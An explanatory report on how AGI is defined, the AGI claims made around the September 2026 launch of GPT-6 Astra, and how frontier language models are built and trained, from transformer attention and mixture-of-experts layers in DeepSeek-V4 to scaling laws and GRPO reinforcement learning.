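# Human-level AGI: how far the current paradigm fixes its architecture and form, and what remains uncertain

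## What “human-level”, “architecture” and “form factor” mean

Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive work that people can. The idea predates the abbreviation. In 1950 Alan Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think as too vague, and proposed an imitation game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Twenty years later the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* in Scientific American. Minsky's list includes reading, manual work and getting along with colleagues, and people who define AGI today still disagree about which of these it requires.

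The disagreement matters more now because most of the leading AI systems of late 2026 appear to share one broad design, and some of the people who build and supply them believe this design has already achieved human-level AGI. Whether human-level AGI will have the same design depends on how "design" and "human level" are defined.

### The network, its training and the system around it

A modern AI system has three nested parts, and claims about its future often confuse them. The innermost is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The network's architecture consists of its layers, how they connect and what each one computes. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes language models built on one architecture, the transformer, as the dominant paradigm through early 2026. A transformer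 takes in a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words, patches of images or similar units, and passes them through a stack of layers in which a mechanism called attention combines information from each token with information from earlier ones. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A model is a network with a particular set of weights, and two models with the same architecture can behave very differently if their weights differ.

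Training sets the values of the weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network predicts the next token across a very large body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September 2026 model, credits years of work on these two methods and on alignment, the effort to make a model act as people intend. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations don't change the network.

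A model on its own only produces tokens. To open a file, press a button or recall last week's work, it needs other software, called the harness, which supplies tools, manages the text the model receives and carries out the actions it specifies. An agent is a model that uses the harness in a loop, acting, reading the result and acting again. The form factor is how people deploy the whole system, whether as a chat assistant, an agent with its own computer, a team of copies, a collection of services or a robot. The same weights can run in several of these forms at once.

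In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it a matter of "details" whether the system is a transformer, and whether its memory has to be stored in the weights or can be kept in notes that it writes for itself. He also declined to describe Astra's architecture. That attitude is fair for a customer, to whom only the behaviour matters, but it is less help to anyone who wants to know what human-level AGI will look like inside, because quite different designs could produce the same behaviour.

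### How much change the current paradigm can absorb

The current paradigm combines choices at all three layers. Developers pretrain a large transformer-based network to predict data, train it further by reinforcement learning, and run it as an agent inside a harness. In the spring of 2026, Brockman was confident that OpenAI's text models would suffice, and said in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the approach "is going to go to AGI". How easily this prediction could be proved wrong depends on how broadly the paradigm is defined. If any system containing a neural network counts, the prediction is nearly irrefutable, since a successful system will probably contain one, but a definition narrow enough to exclude a more efficient form of attention would make the prediction false as soon as engineers adopted one.

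Where the current paradigm ends is partly a choice, since no authority has fixed the boundary. One workable rule is that a system falls outside the paradigm when some part of the definition is no longer true of it. Under this rule, the paradigm includes systems with more efficient attention, layers split into many small networks of which only a few run for each token, new kinds of data, far more reinforcement learning, better tools and better note-taking. A system that skipped pretraining and learned from its own actions from the start would fall outside.

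Some cases are borderline. Replacing every attention layer with another mechanism, and changing nothing else, would strictly be a new paradigm under the definition, but a mild departure because the training and harness would stay the same. Models whose weights keep changing after release are harder to classify. If the changes came from more of the same prediction and reinforcement training, they would extend the current paradigm but still fall within it. A new learning rule would be a better reason to call it a different paradigm.

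The requirement that AGI keep learning falls on both sides of this line. The online essay *Real AGI* reserves the term for entities that reason, reflect on their own thinking, act autonomously and learn continuously, and its author expects developers to build them by adding parts to a language model. The essay distinguishes at least four kinds of continuous learning in people. Two have rough counterparts that need no change to the model's weights. Working memory corresponds to the context window, the amount of input a model can take into account at once, and memory for particular events corresponds to a searchable store of text. The other two, the gradual build-up of knowledge and habits and learning from reward, would require updating the weights during use.

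Bakshi argues that no advance in architecture could be enough by itself, because general intelligence also depends on institutions, incentives and knowledge passed down across generations. This is a conceptual argument drawn from law and anthropology, so it cannot show that a particular system will fail. But it does expose a weakness in many comparisons between people and AI. People at work rely on colleagues, records and tools, so the fair comparison is with a model in its harness, not the bare network.

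### Four definitions of human level

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in the Australian magazine Information Age. This definition is appealing because it concerns a consequence people care about. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the definition ranks productivity above care or ethical judgement. A model could therefore cross the threshold without changing, because the labour market had changed.

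*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert forecasts with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are poor guides now, but the 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding milestones still shows how much wording matters.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades systems on two scales, performance and breadth, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. A superb chess program and a mediocre generalist therefore get different ratings. According to Aguilera Briones, the framework rated frontier language models "Emerging AGI", its first level, while a later level, "Competent AGI", is closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. That rating applies to models from 2024 and earlier.

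Any measure of breadth requires a choice of tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes that choice explicit. It defines generality as the expected value of *f(t)*, a model's performance on task *t* on a scale from 0 to 1, when tasks are drawn from a distribution *Q*. Much of the dispute about breadth is then about which *Q* to use. If *Q* weights tasks in proportion to the wages people earn for them, the measure is close to OpenAI's.

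Dhar and colleagues point out that an average can also mislead, because two models with the same mean may fail on different tasks, one on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They plot success against difficulty and define Γ = 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread of success along the difficulty axis. A model that succeeds up to some level of difficulty and then declines cleanly gets a high Γ. A weak model that managed only the easy tasks would also get a high Γ, so a separate number is needed to measure how difficult a task the model can handle.

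*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the tests psychologists use on people. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, it divides this into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with both scoring zero for storing long-term memories.

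The scoring is deliberately strict, so a system with perfect marks for nine abilities and no lasting memory would score 90% and still not qualify, however much work it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out specialised professional knowledge and all physical skill, and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation. The newest system in their published scores is GPT-5, which is a generation older than Astra.

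The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, follows the researcher François Chollet in focusing on how efficiently a system learns rather than on the skills it has accumulated. It defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, but does not call the model AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the world is not. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales similarly told Information Age that the benchmark covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence.

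GPT-5 passes one definition of human-level and fails another. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nine out of ten for general knowledge. It therefore passes a definition that requires only matching a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It falls 43 points short of theirs, and its largest single loss is the ten points for storing memories. Testing GPT-5 further would not settle which verdict is right, because the two definitions differ on whether strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another.

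Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise for the generative systems of 2024 and 2025. They qualified as AGI under a definition based on task performance, but not under the Levels of AGI, the psychometric profile or skill acquisition. The result under the economic definition was undecided because evidence that the systems had replaced labour was lacking. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence on skill acquisition, which included a best competition score of 24% on an earlier ARC benchmark, is now out of date. The finding that the verdict changes with the definition does not depend on those numbers.

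### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer about the timing when he spoke to Stratechery, saying that the moment might have been the previous model, Astra, or the next one.

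Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang's own record is a better reason for caution than this commercial interest, since he had already said in March that AGI "has already been achieved", as Kahn reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that in March he pointed to the popularity of AI agents. It is hard to treat both statements as dating the same event.

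Neither executive offered a test for AGI. According to The Next Web, Brockman was using OpenAI's definition, systems generally smarter than humans. But in the Stratechery interview, Brockman called AGI "almost blurry", said people have their own definitions of it, and did not give one himself.

Brockman's exact phrase was "almost this blurry thing". A precise answer matters less now. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to AGI, but *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman as saying at the briefing that it no longer did and that AGI had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Information Age, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

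The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after Astra's launch. The paper compares Astra's results with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed over the years, and notes that no empirical test is generally accepted. The results it collects are strong but uneven: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work).

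For two of the older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society found no result for Astra itself and relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test looks for creations that a system's designers cannot account for. The Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The proposals it reviews include an employment test, a robot student test, ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, and the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A model without a body cannot attempt the coffee test, so failing it might reflect the model's form factor and reveal little about its network.

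The Society also insists on distinguishing between systems when assessing their abilities. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the Society wrote. If it holds, it is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but the discovery does not count toward the claim that Astra is AGI.

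## The network inside frontier models

Brockman declined to describe Astra's architecture, so open-weight models give the clearest view of a frontier network. Their developers release the trained weights along with a configuration file that lists the layers, their sizes and the type of attention each one uses. A well-documented example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and a context window of one million tokens. It uses only 49 billion of its parameters, about 3%, to process each token. It is recognisably a transformer, although DeepSeek has modified almost every component.

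### From one token to the next

Suppose the model receives the text "The capital of Australia is". Software splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000, then uses a table in the model's weights to replace each token with its embedding, a vector (list) of 7,168 numbers. At this stage the vector for "is" is the same as in any other sentence, so it contains nothing about Australia.

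The vector then passes through 61 layers. Each has an attention step, followed by a feed-forward step that processes each token's vector separately. In a standard transformer, neither step replaces the vector *x*. Each computes a correction *F*(*x*) and adds it:

*x* ← *x* + *F*(*x*)

This addition, called the residual connection, gives information a direct path from the embedding to the output. During training, the error signal follows the same path in reverse, which makes very deep networks practical to train.

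In the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Loosely, the query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. The result for token *t* is a weighted average of values:

outputₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

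The sums run over all tokens up to and including *t*, and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A query and a key that point in similar directions have a large dot product, so the key's token gets more weight. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores in a moderate range. Taking the exponentials and dividing by their sum, an operation called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. In the Australian sentence, "is" might draw mostly on "capital" and "Australia", though real attention patterns are rarely this simple. Every layer of V4-Pro does this calculation with 128 sets of queries, called heads.

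The feed-forward step contains most of the model's parameters. The original transformer sent every token through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. V4-Pro instead uses a mixture of experts, with 385 feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer. One expert runs for every token, while a router scores the other 384 and activates six. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters, so the experts in all 61 layers have about 1.55 trillion. The seven that run per layer for each token total 28 billion parameters across all layers. Most of the other parameters used for each token belong to attention.

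"Expert" is a slightly misleading name, because nobody assigns the networks their subjects. In V4-Pro's first three layers, a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's identity, with no learned choice. During training, DeepSeek found that sudden jumps in the model's error coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make these values worse. Two remedies worked: choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the network's weights, and capping the extreme values. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why.

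DeepSeek also changed the residual connection. V4-Pro keeps four parallel versions of each token's vector, stacked in a matrix *X*, and updates them by

*X* ← *BX* + *C F*(*AX*)

Here *A* blends the four versions into one input for the layer, *C* distributes the layer's output among them, and *B* mixes them with each other. An earlier form of this idea often became numerically unstable in networks with many layers. DeepSeek's version requires the entries of *B* to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1, so repeated mixing cannot amplify the signal.

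After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector for "is" by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A well-trained model should give "Canberra" one of the highest probabilities.

### Why long contexts are expensive

Because each token attends to every token before it, a text of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons per head in every layer. That is about half a million for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, identifies this quadratic growth as the main computational burden of reading a long input. When a model writes, the burden is on memory instead.

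When the model adds a token, the keys and values of all earlier tokens stay the same, since no token draws on later ones. The server therefore stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and under full attention the server must read all of it to generate each new one. One common configuration keeps eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each with 128 numbers of two bytes, which takes 4,096 bytes. Over 61 layers, that is about 250 kilobytes per token, or 250 gigabytes for a single conversation of a million tokens. The problem is especially acute for agents. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the harness adds the result of every tool call to the context, which increases the work needed for every later token.

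V4-Pro reduces both requirements with two kinds of attention, which alternate after the first two layers. In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one using a learned weighted average, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small component called the indexer, which uses little compute, scores all of these against the current token, and the model attends only to the 1,024 that score highest. In heavily compressed attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens then become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to them all. In both kinds, the model also attends to the latest 128 tokens without compression.

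The two kinds of layer have complementary weaknesses. The sparse layers attend to about 0.4% of a million-token text in fairly fine detail, and miss a passage altogether if the indexer scores it low. The heavily compressed layers cover the whole text, but a name or number can be lost when 128 tokens are averaged together.

DeepSeek estimates that at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2, even though it activates more parameters per token (49 billion against 37 billion). V3.2 was already fairly efficient because it used sparse attention. V4-Pro's cache is roughly 5 gigabytes, about 2% of the size of the cache in the common configuration above. These are the developer's own estimates, but calculating the cache size from the published dimensions gives nearly the same result.

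A model that can hold a million tokens may not use them well. Hugging Face reports that V4-Pro's accuracy on a retrieval test with eight target passages stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 0.59 at a million. Compression may be part of the reason, but it can't be the only one, because Tan and colleagues note that full attention also becomes less reliable when more candidates compete for the same weights.

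Computation still grows with length in V4-Pro, because the indexer has to score every compressed entry. In *Recursive Sparse Attention*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) arrange the cache as a tree in which each node summarises 16 below it. The search starts at the top and opens only the most promising nodes, so the computation it needs grows with the logarithm of the length. They adapted a model of 4 billion parameters on texts of 32,000 tokens and tested it at a million, where it scored 60.5 on a long-context benchmark, against 40.0 for the best alternative. The improvement is large, but the score is still too low to rely on, and the model is 400 times smaller than V4-Pro.

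DeepSeek has moved on from V4-Pro's design. V4-Pro had its general release on 13 August 2026. Less than a month later, DeepSeek (2026) announced that V4.1-Flash would handle all V4-Pro requests from 14 September until a V4.1-Pro was ready. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4-Pro. Its 40 layers are split into two halves, and the second half takes its long-range keys and values from the first half's final output. The model therefore activates only 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt, compared with 16 billion when generating text. DeepSeek's model card, reproduced in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, puts the main cache at 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. The model also has a 196-billion-parameter lookup table indexed by the tokens in the text.

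Before any further training, the smaller model scored 42.3 on a test of factual recall, against V4-Pro's 55.2, as one might expect if a network's capacity for facts depends on its total size. After that training, it resolved 74.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, against V4-Pro's 62.7%. This lead can't be attributed to the architecture alone, because DeepSeek also changed the training data and generated many more practice tasks for agents. In October the company released another version, with new weights and an identical architecture according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model.

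### What open-weight models share and where they differ

By September 2026, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* included 102 models, from a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters to Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. Tan and colleagues compared eleven high-scoring open-weight models that they took from a public leaderboard on 22 September. Ten of them use a mixture of experts and, judging by their published sizes, activate roughly 3% to 6% of their parameters for each token they write. The exception is Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model.

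The design of the experts is also fairly standard. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual combination as many small experts, a router that picks the top few for each token, sometimes a shared expert, and a mechanism that spreads the work evenly. It is still unsettled whether experts should differ in size, whether all layers should share a single pool of experts, and whether attention should use experts too.

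Attention varies much more. The eleven models fall into four groups according to how most of their layers handle earlier tokens:

| Attention in most layers | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, with another kind in the remaining layers | 5 | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Selected or compressed entries | 4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3 |
| A sliding window, with full attention in the remaining layers | 1 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
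| Full attention throughout | 1 | K2-Horizon |

The simplest way to reduce attention's computation is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent ones. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Arcee AI's Trinity Large, which has three windowed layers for every global one and a window of 4,096 tokens. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 also mixes local and global layers. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, these are meaningful changes for long contexts, but the basic transformer block is still recognisable.

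Linear attention is a bigger change, because it replaces the growing cache with a matrix *S* of fixed size. In a simple version, the layer updates the matrix at every token and reads from it with the query:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ, outputₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old information fades. Without fading, the output is Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ, which is ordinary attention with the softmax removed. This lets the layer keep a running sum of the products of keys and values and discard the individual tokens, so the computation for each new token doesn't depend on how much text came before. But everything has to fit in one matrix, so memories interfere with each other, and the layer can't look up the exact wording of an earlier sentence. The matrix also lasts only as long as the current text, unlike a change to the weights.

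Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, a refined form of linear attention that corrects what the matrix already holds for a key instead of simply adding to it. Qwen's developers first tried the design in Qwen3-Next, with three DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention, and then adopted it for their main series. Raschka explains that the full-attention layers remain because DeltaNet retrieves content less precisely. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly the same ratio. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers in Kimi K3's published configuration, and finds that the median share of full attention across seven designs from 2026 is about a quarter.

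Tan and colleagues, however, conclude that attention designs overall are diversifying, not converging. In their wider inventory, models that mix types of attention or memory made up none of the 6 classifiable releases from 2022–2023, 9 of 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of 27 from 2026. The two findings are compatible, because developers who choose linear hybrids seem to have settled on similar proportions while others choose different mechanisms. But the evidence for similar proportions comes from only seven designs, and it doesn't show whether several teams discovered the ratio independently or copied it from one team that published it.

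Developers often copy each other's model designs. Raschka describes Kimi K2.5 as similar to a scaled-up DeepSeek V3, and notes that GLM-5, from the Chinese company z.AI, adopted two of DeepSeek's attention mechanisms. When such models share a design, that is weaker evidence for the design than if their developers had each chosen it independently.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, shows that the trend doesn't run in one direction. Its early models combined linear attention with full attention. MiniMax M2.5, released in February 2026 with 230 billion parameters, went back to using only full attention, with no sliding window or similar shortcut, and was popular with developers as a cheap and capable coding model. Four months later, MiniMax-M3 used sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. This history suggests that linear attention was not clearly better than full attention, and that full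 attention was probably not good enough for long contexts.

Despite this variety, each of the eleven leading models keeps some way of retrieving individual earlier tokens or compressed groups of them, rather than relying on a fixed-size state alone. This is the best evidence in the comparison that attention does something its more efficient substitutes don't yet do, although it doesn't rule out a future model that works without attention. Tan and colleagues also warn against crediting any mechanism with a model's quality, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

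Comparisons between some models suggest that architectural differences affect cost more than ability. Trinity Large has sliding windows and several other additions, yet before fine-tuning it performed almost identically to GLM-4.5, a model of similar size. Nanbeige 4.1, a 3-billion-parameter model, has nearly the same components as the older Llama 3.2, and Raschka attributes most of its improvement over its predecessor to additional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

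Developers are also changing what goes into the network. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing Kimi K2's pretraining on about 15 trillion mixed image and text tokens, and its experiments favoured introducing images early. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on both images and text from the start. These models use a separate vision network to turn an image into vectors that the transformer can process alongside words. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate vision network. It feeds patches of images and raw audio into the transformer through simple linear projections, according to erogol in *Machine Learns #72*. Transformers therefore aren't restricted to language, though these designs don't settle whether pictures and sound give them an adequate understanding of the physical world.

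### Writing more than one token at a time

All the models above produce text from left to right, but some already go beyond one token per pass to speed this up. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash predicts three additional tokens at each step. V4.1-Flash drafts several tokens using little compute and then checks them, a method called speculative decoding.

Diffusion language models depart further from token-by-token output. They learn to restore passages in which some tokens have been hidden or replaced. To write, the model starts with a block of meaningless or blank tokens and improves the whole block over several passes. A word near the end can therefore influence one near the beginning, which is impossible when a model writes strictly from left to right without revising.

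DiffusionGemma, a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, works on blocks of 256 tokens. According to erogol, it produces more than 1,100 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and easier tasks take fewer passes. However, it is 5 to 20 points less accurate than the version that writes one token at a time. That is a large loss of accuracy in exchange for speed, particularly in long tasks where one error can spoil what follows. But this result comes from converting one existing model, so it doesn't establish the method's limits.

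If diffusion did close the gap, the main change would be to the procedure around the network. This includes the KV cache, which saves computation only if earlier tokens stay fixed once written. DiffusionGemma is a rebuilt transformer that still learns by predicting missing data, so it belongs to the current paradigm under the definition used so far. It is less clear whether JEPA, a proposed alternative that predicts abstract representations instead of the data itself, also belongs.

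### What the closed models leave unknown

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their flagship GPT, Claude and Gemini models private, so outsiders can't inspect these models in this way. Outsiders can't verify how many parameters the models have or how many are active, what kind of attention they use, how they store long contexts, or whether they contain some component that no open model has. The "T" in GPT stands for "transformer", but the name doesn't establish the design of the current models. Google publishes summaries of its models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026. A summary can describe a design, but outsiders can't use it to check that description as they can with published weights. Prices and response speeds offer hints about the design, but they also depend on hardware and profit margins.

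Open models are good evidence of what a publicly known design can do. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 90.6%, compared with 89.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2%, compared with 51.8% for Claude Opus 5.0, 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.9% for Astra. DeepSeek ran V4.1-Flash in its own harness, so small differences mean little, but the gap on the harder test is too large to dismiss. It could come from more computing power, better data, more reinforcement learning or an unpublished change to the network, and benchmark scores don't show which.

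There is reason to expect the closed networks to resemble the open ones. Ideas circulate between companies, and DeepSeek's report cites OpenAI for two of the techniques it uses, one in attention and one for stabilising training. Google and OpenAI have also both released open-weight models, which are transformers too. But a company has little reason to put its most valuable discoveries into a model it gives away, and developers who publish their weights may favour designs that are cheap for other people to run. It is therefore safer to infer a general similarity than any particular detail, such as the proportion of linear layers.

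*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* mentions a flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which its developer previewed in July 2026 without revealing its attention layout. It appears to be the model that Tan and colleagues listed a month later as Qwen3.8-2.4T, which uses the familiar layout of three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full attention layer. This is slight evidence that the details companies leave out are ordinary, but Qwen had already published the same design in smaller models, and Anthropic has no comparable series of open models from which to guess its design.

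## How the models are trained to reason and act

A new network of any design produces nonsense because its weights start as random numbers. Pretraining gives it most of its knowledge and its command of language, and reinforcement learning then makes it better at solving problems and using tools. Both methods are public, but companies mostly don't publish the details of how they apply them to their best models.

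### Pretraining

At every position in a training text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that really came next:

L = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the *n* tokens of the text. If the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Canberra" does come next, that token adds 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and training can use trillions of tokens. Many abilities help with prediction. For example, a network that can do physics will better predict the last line of a worked physics problem.

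The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes Beam, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. About 35% of the tokens came from English web pages, 35% from code and 24% from science and mathematics. Only 13.7 trillion were distinct, so the model was trained on each one 1.7 times on average.

Many developers add a stage called mid-training, which uses the same loss as pretraining but more carefully chosen data. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models, the largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training. During mid-training, its developers extended its context window to 512,000 tokens and introduced records of agents at work into the training data.

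### What a scaling law predicts

Before training Beam at full size, Reflection trained a series of smaller models and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

*C* is the computation used in training, *a* is positive, *b* is negative, and *c* is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The returns diminish steeply. If *b* were −0.1, ten times the computation would remove about a fifth of the gap between the loss and the floor, and halving the gap would take about a thousand times the computation. The smaller models had between 300 million and 6 billion active parameters, and Beam, with 23.4 billion, matched the loss the curve predicted. The relationship held over a 10,000-fold range of computation.

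Developers also use the curve to judge changes to the recipe, by estimating how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the new recipe's loss. Reflection treated differences below 5% as noise.

A scaling law forecasts average loss for one recipe on one kind of text, but it doesn't forecast which abilities a model will have, because the average gives a routine comma the same weight as the decisive step of a proof. Ordinary benchmarks don't fully predict those abilities either. *No Second Run* (2026) cautions that a pretrained model's scores may stall while its potential to improve with further training is still growing.

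In small experiments, pretraining loss is a good guide to how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher on the puzzles afterwards. At the largest amount of reinforcement learning, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score (a rank correlation of 0.99, ignoring the sign). Models pretrained on more data also improved faster under reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. However, the formula does not identify the point at which a model matches a person, so a smooth curve is not evidence that models will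 reach that point.

### One update of reinforcement learning

A pretrained model continues text rather than following instructions. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. For Beam, this short stage taught the format of conversations and tool calls and introduced some reasoning. The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers software can check. DeepSeek-V4 and Beam both use versions of the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm.

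Suppose the model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program finds that only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average to get an "advantage", which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write in essentially this form:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

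The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

A toy model with a single weight *z*, the log-odds of answering correctly, illustrates the effect. At a success rate of 25%, *z* is −1.10. Raising *z* increases the log-probability of a correct answer at a rate of 0.75 and lowers that of a wrong answer at a rate of 0.25. The average push on *z* is (1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 4, or about 0.43. With a step size of 0.5, *z* rises to −0.88 and the success rate to 29%. In a real model, each update changes billions of weights by tiny amounts.

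The chips that generate attempts often run slightly older weights than the chips that train the model. The algorithm therefore divides each token's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes a limit such as 1.2, which prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

The reward covers the whole attempt, so a flawed argument that happens to reach the right answer is reinforced too. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reflection therefore cut a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million, removing those that were faulty, too easy or too hard for its model.

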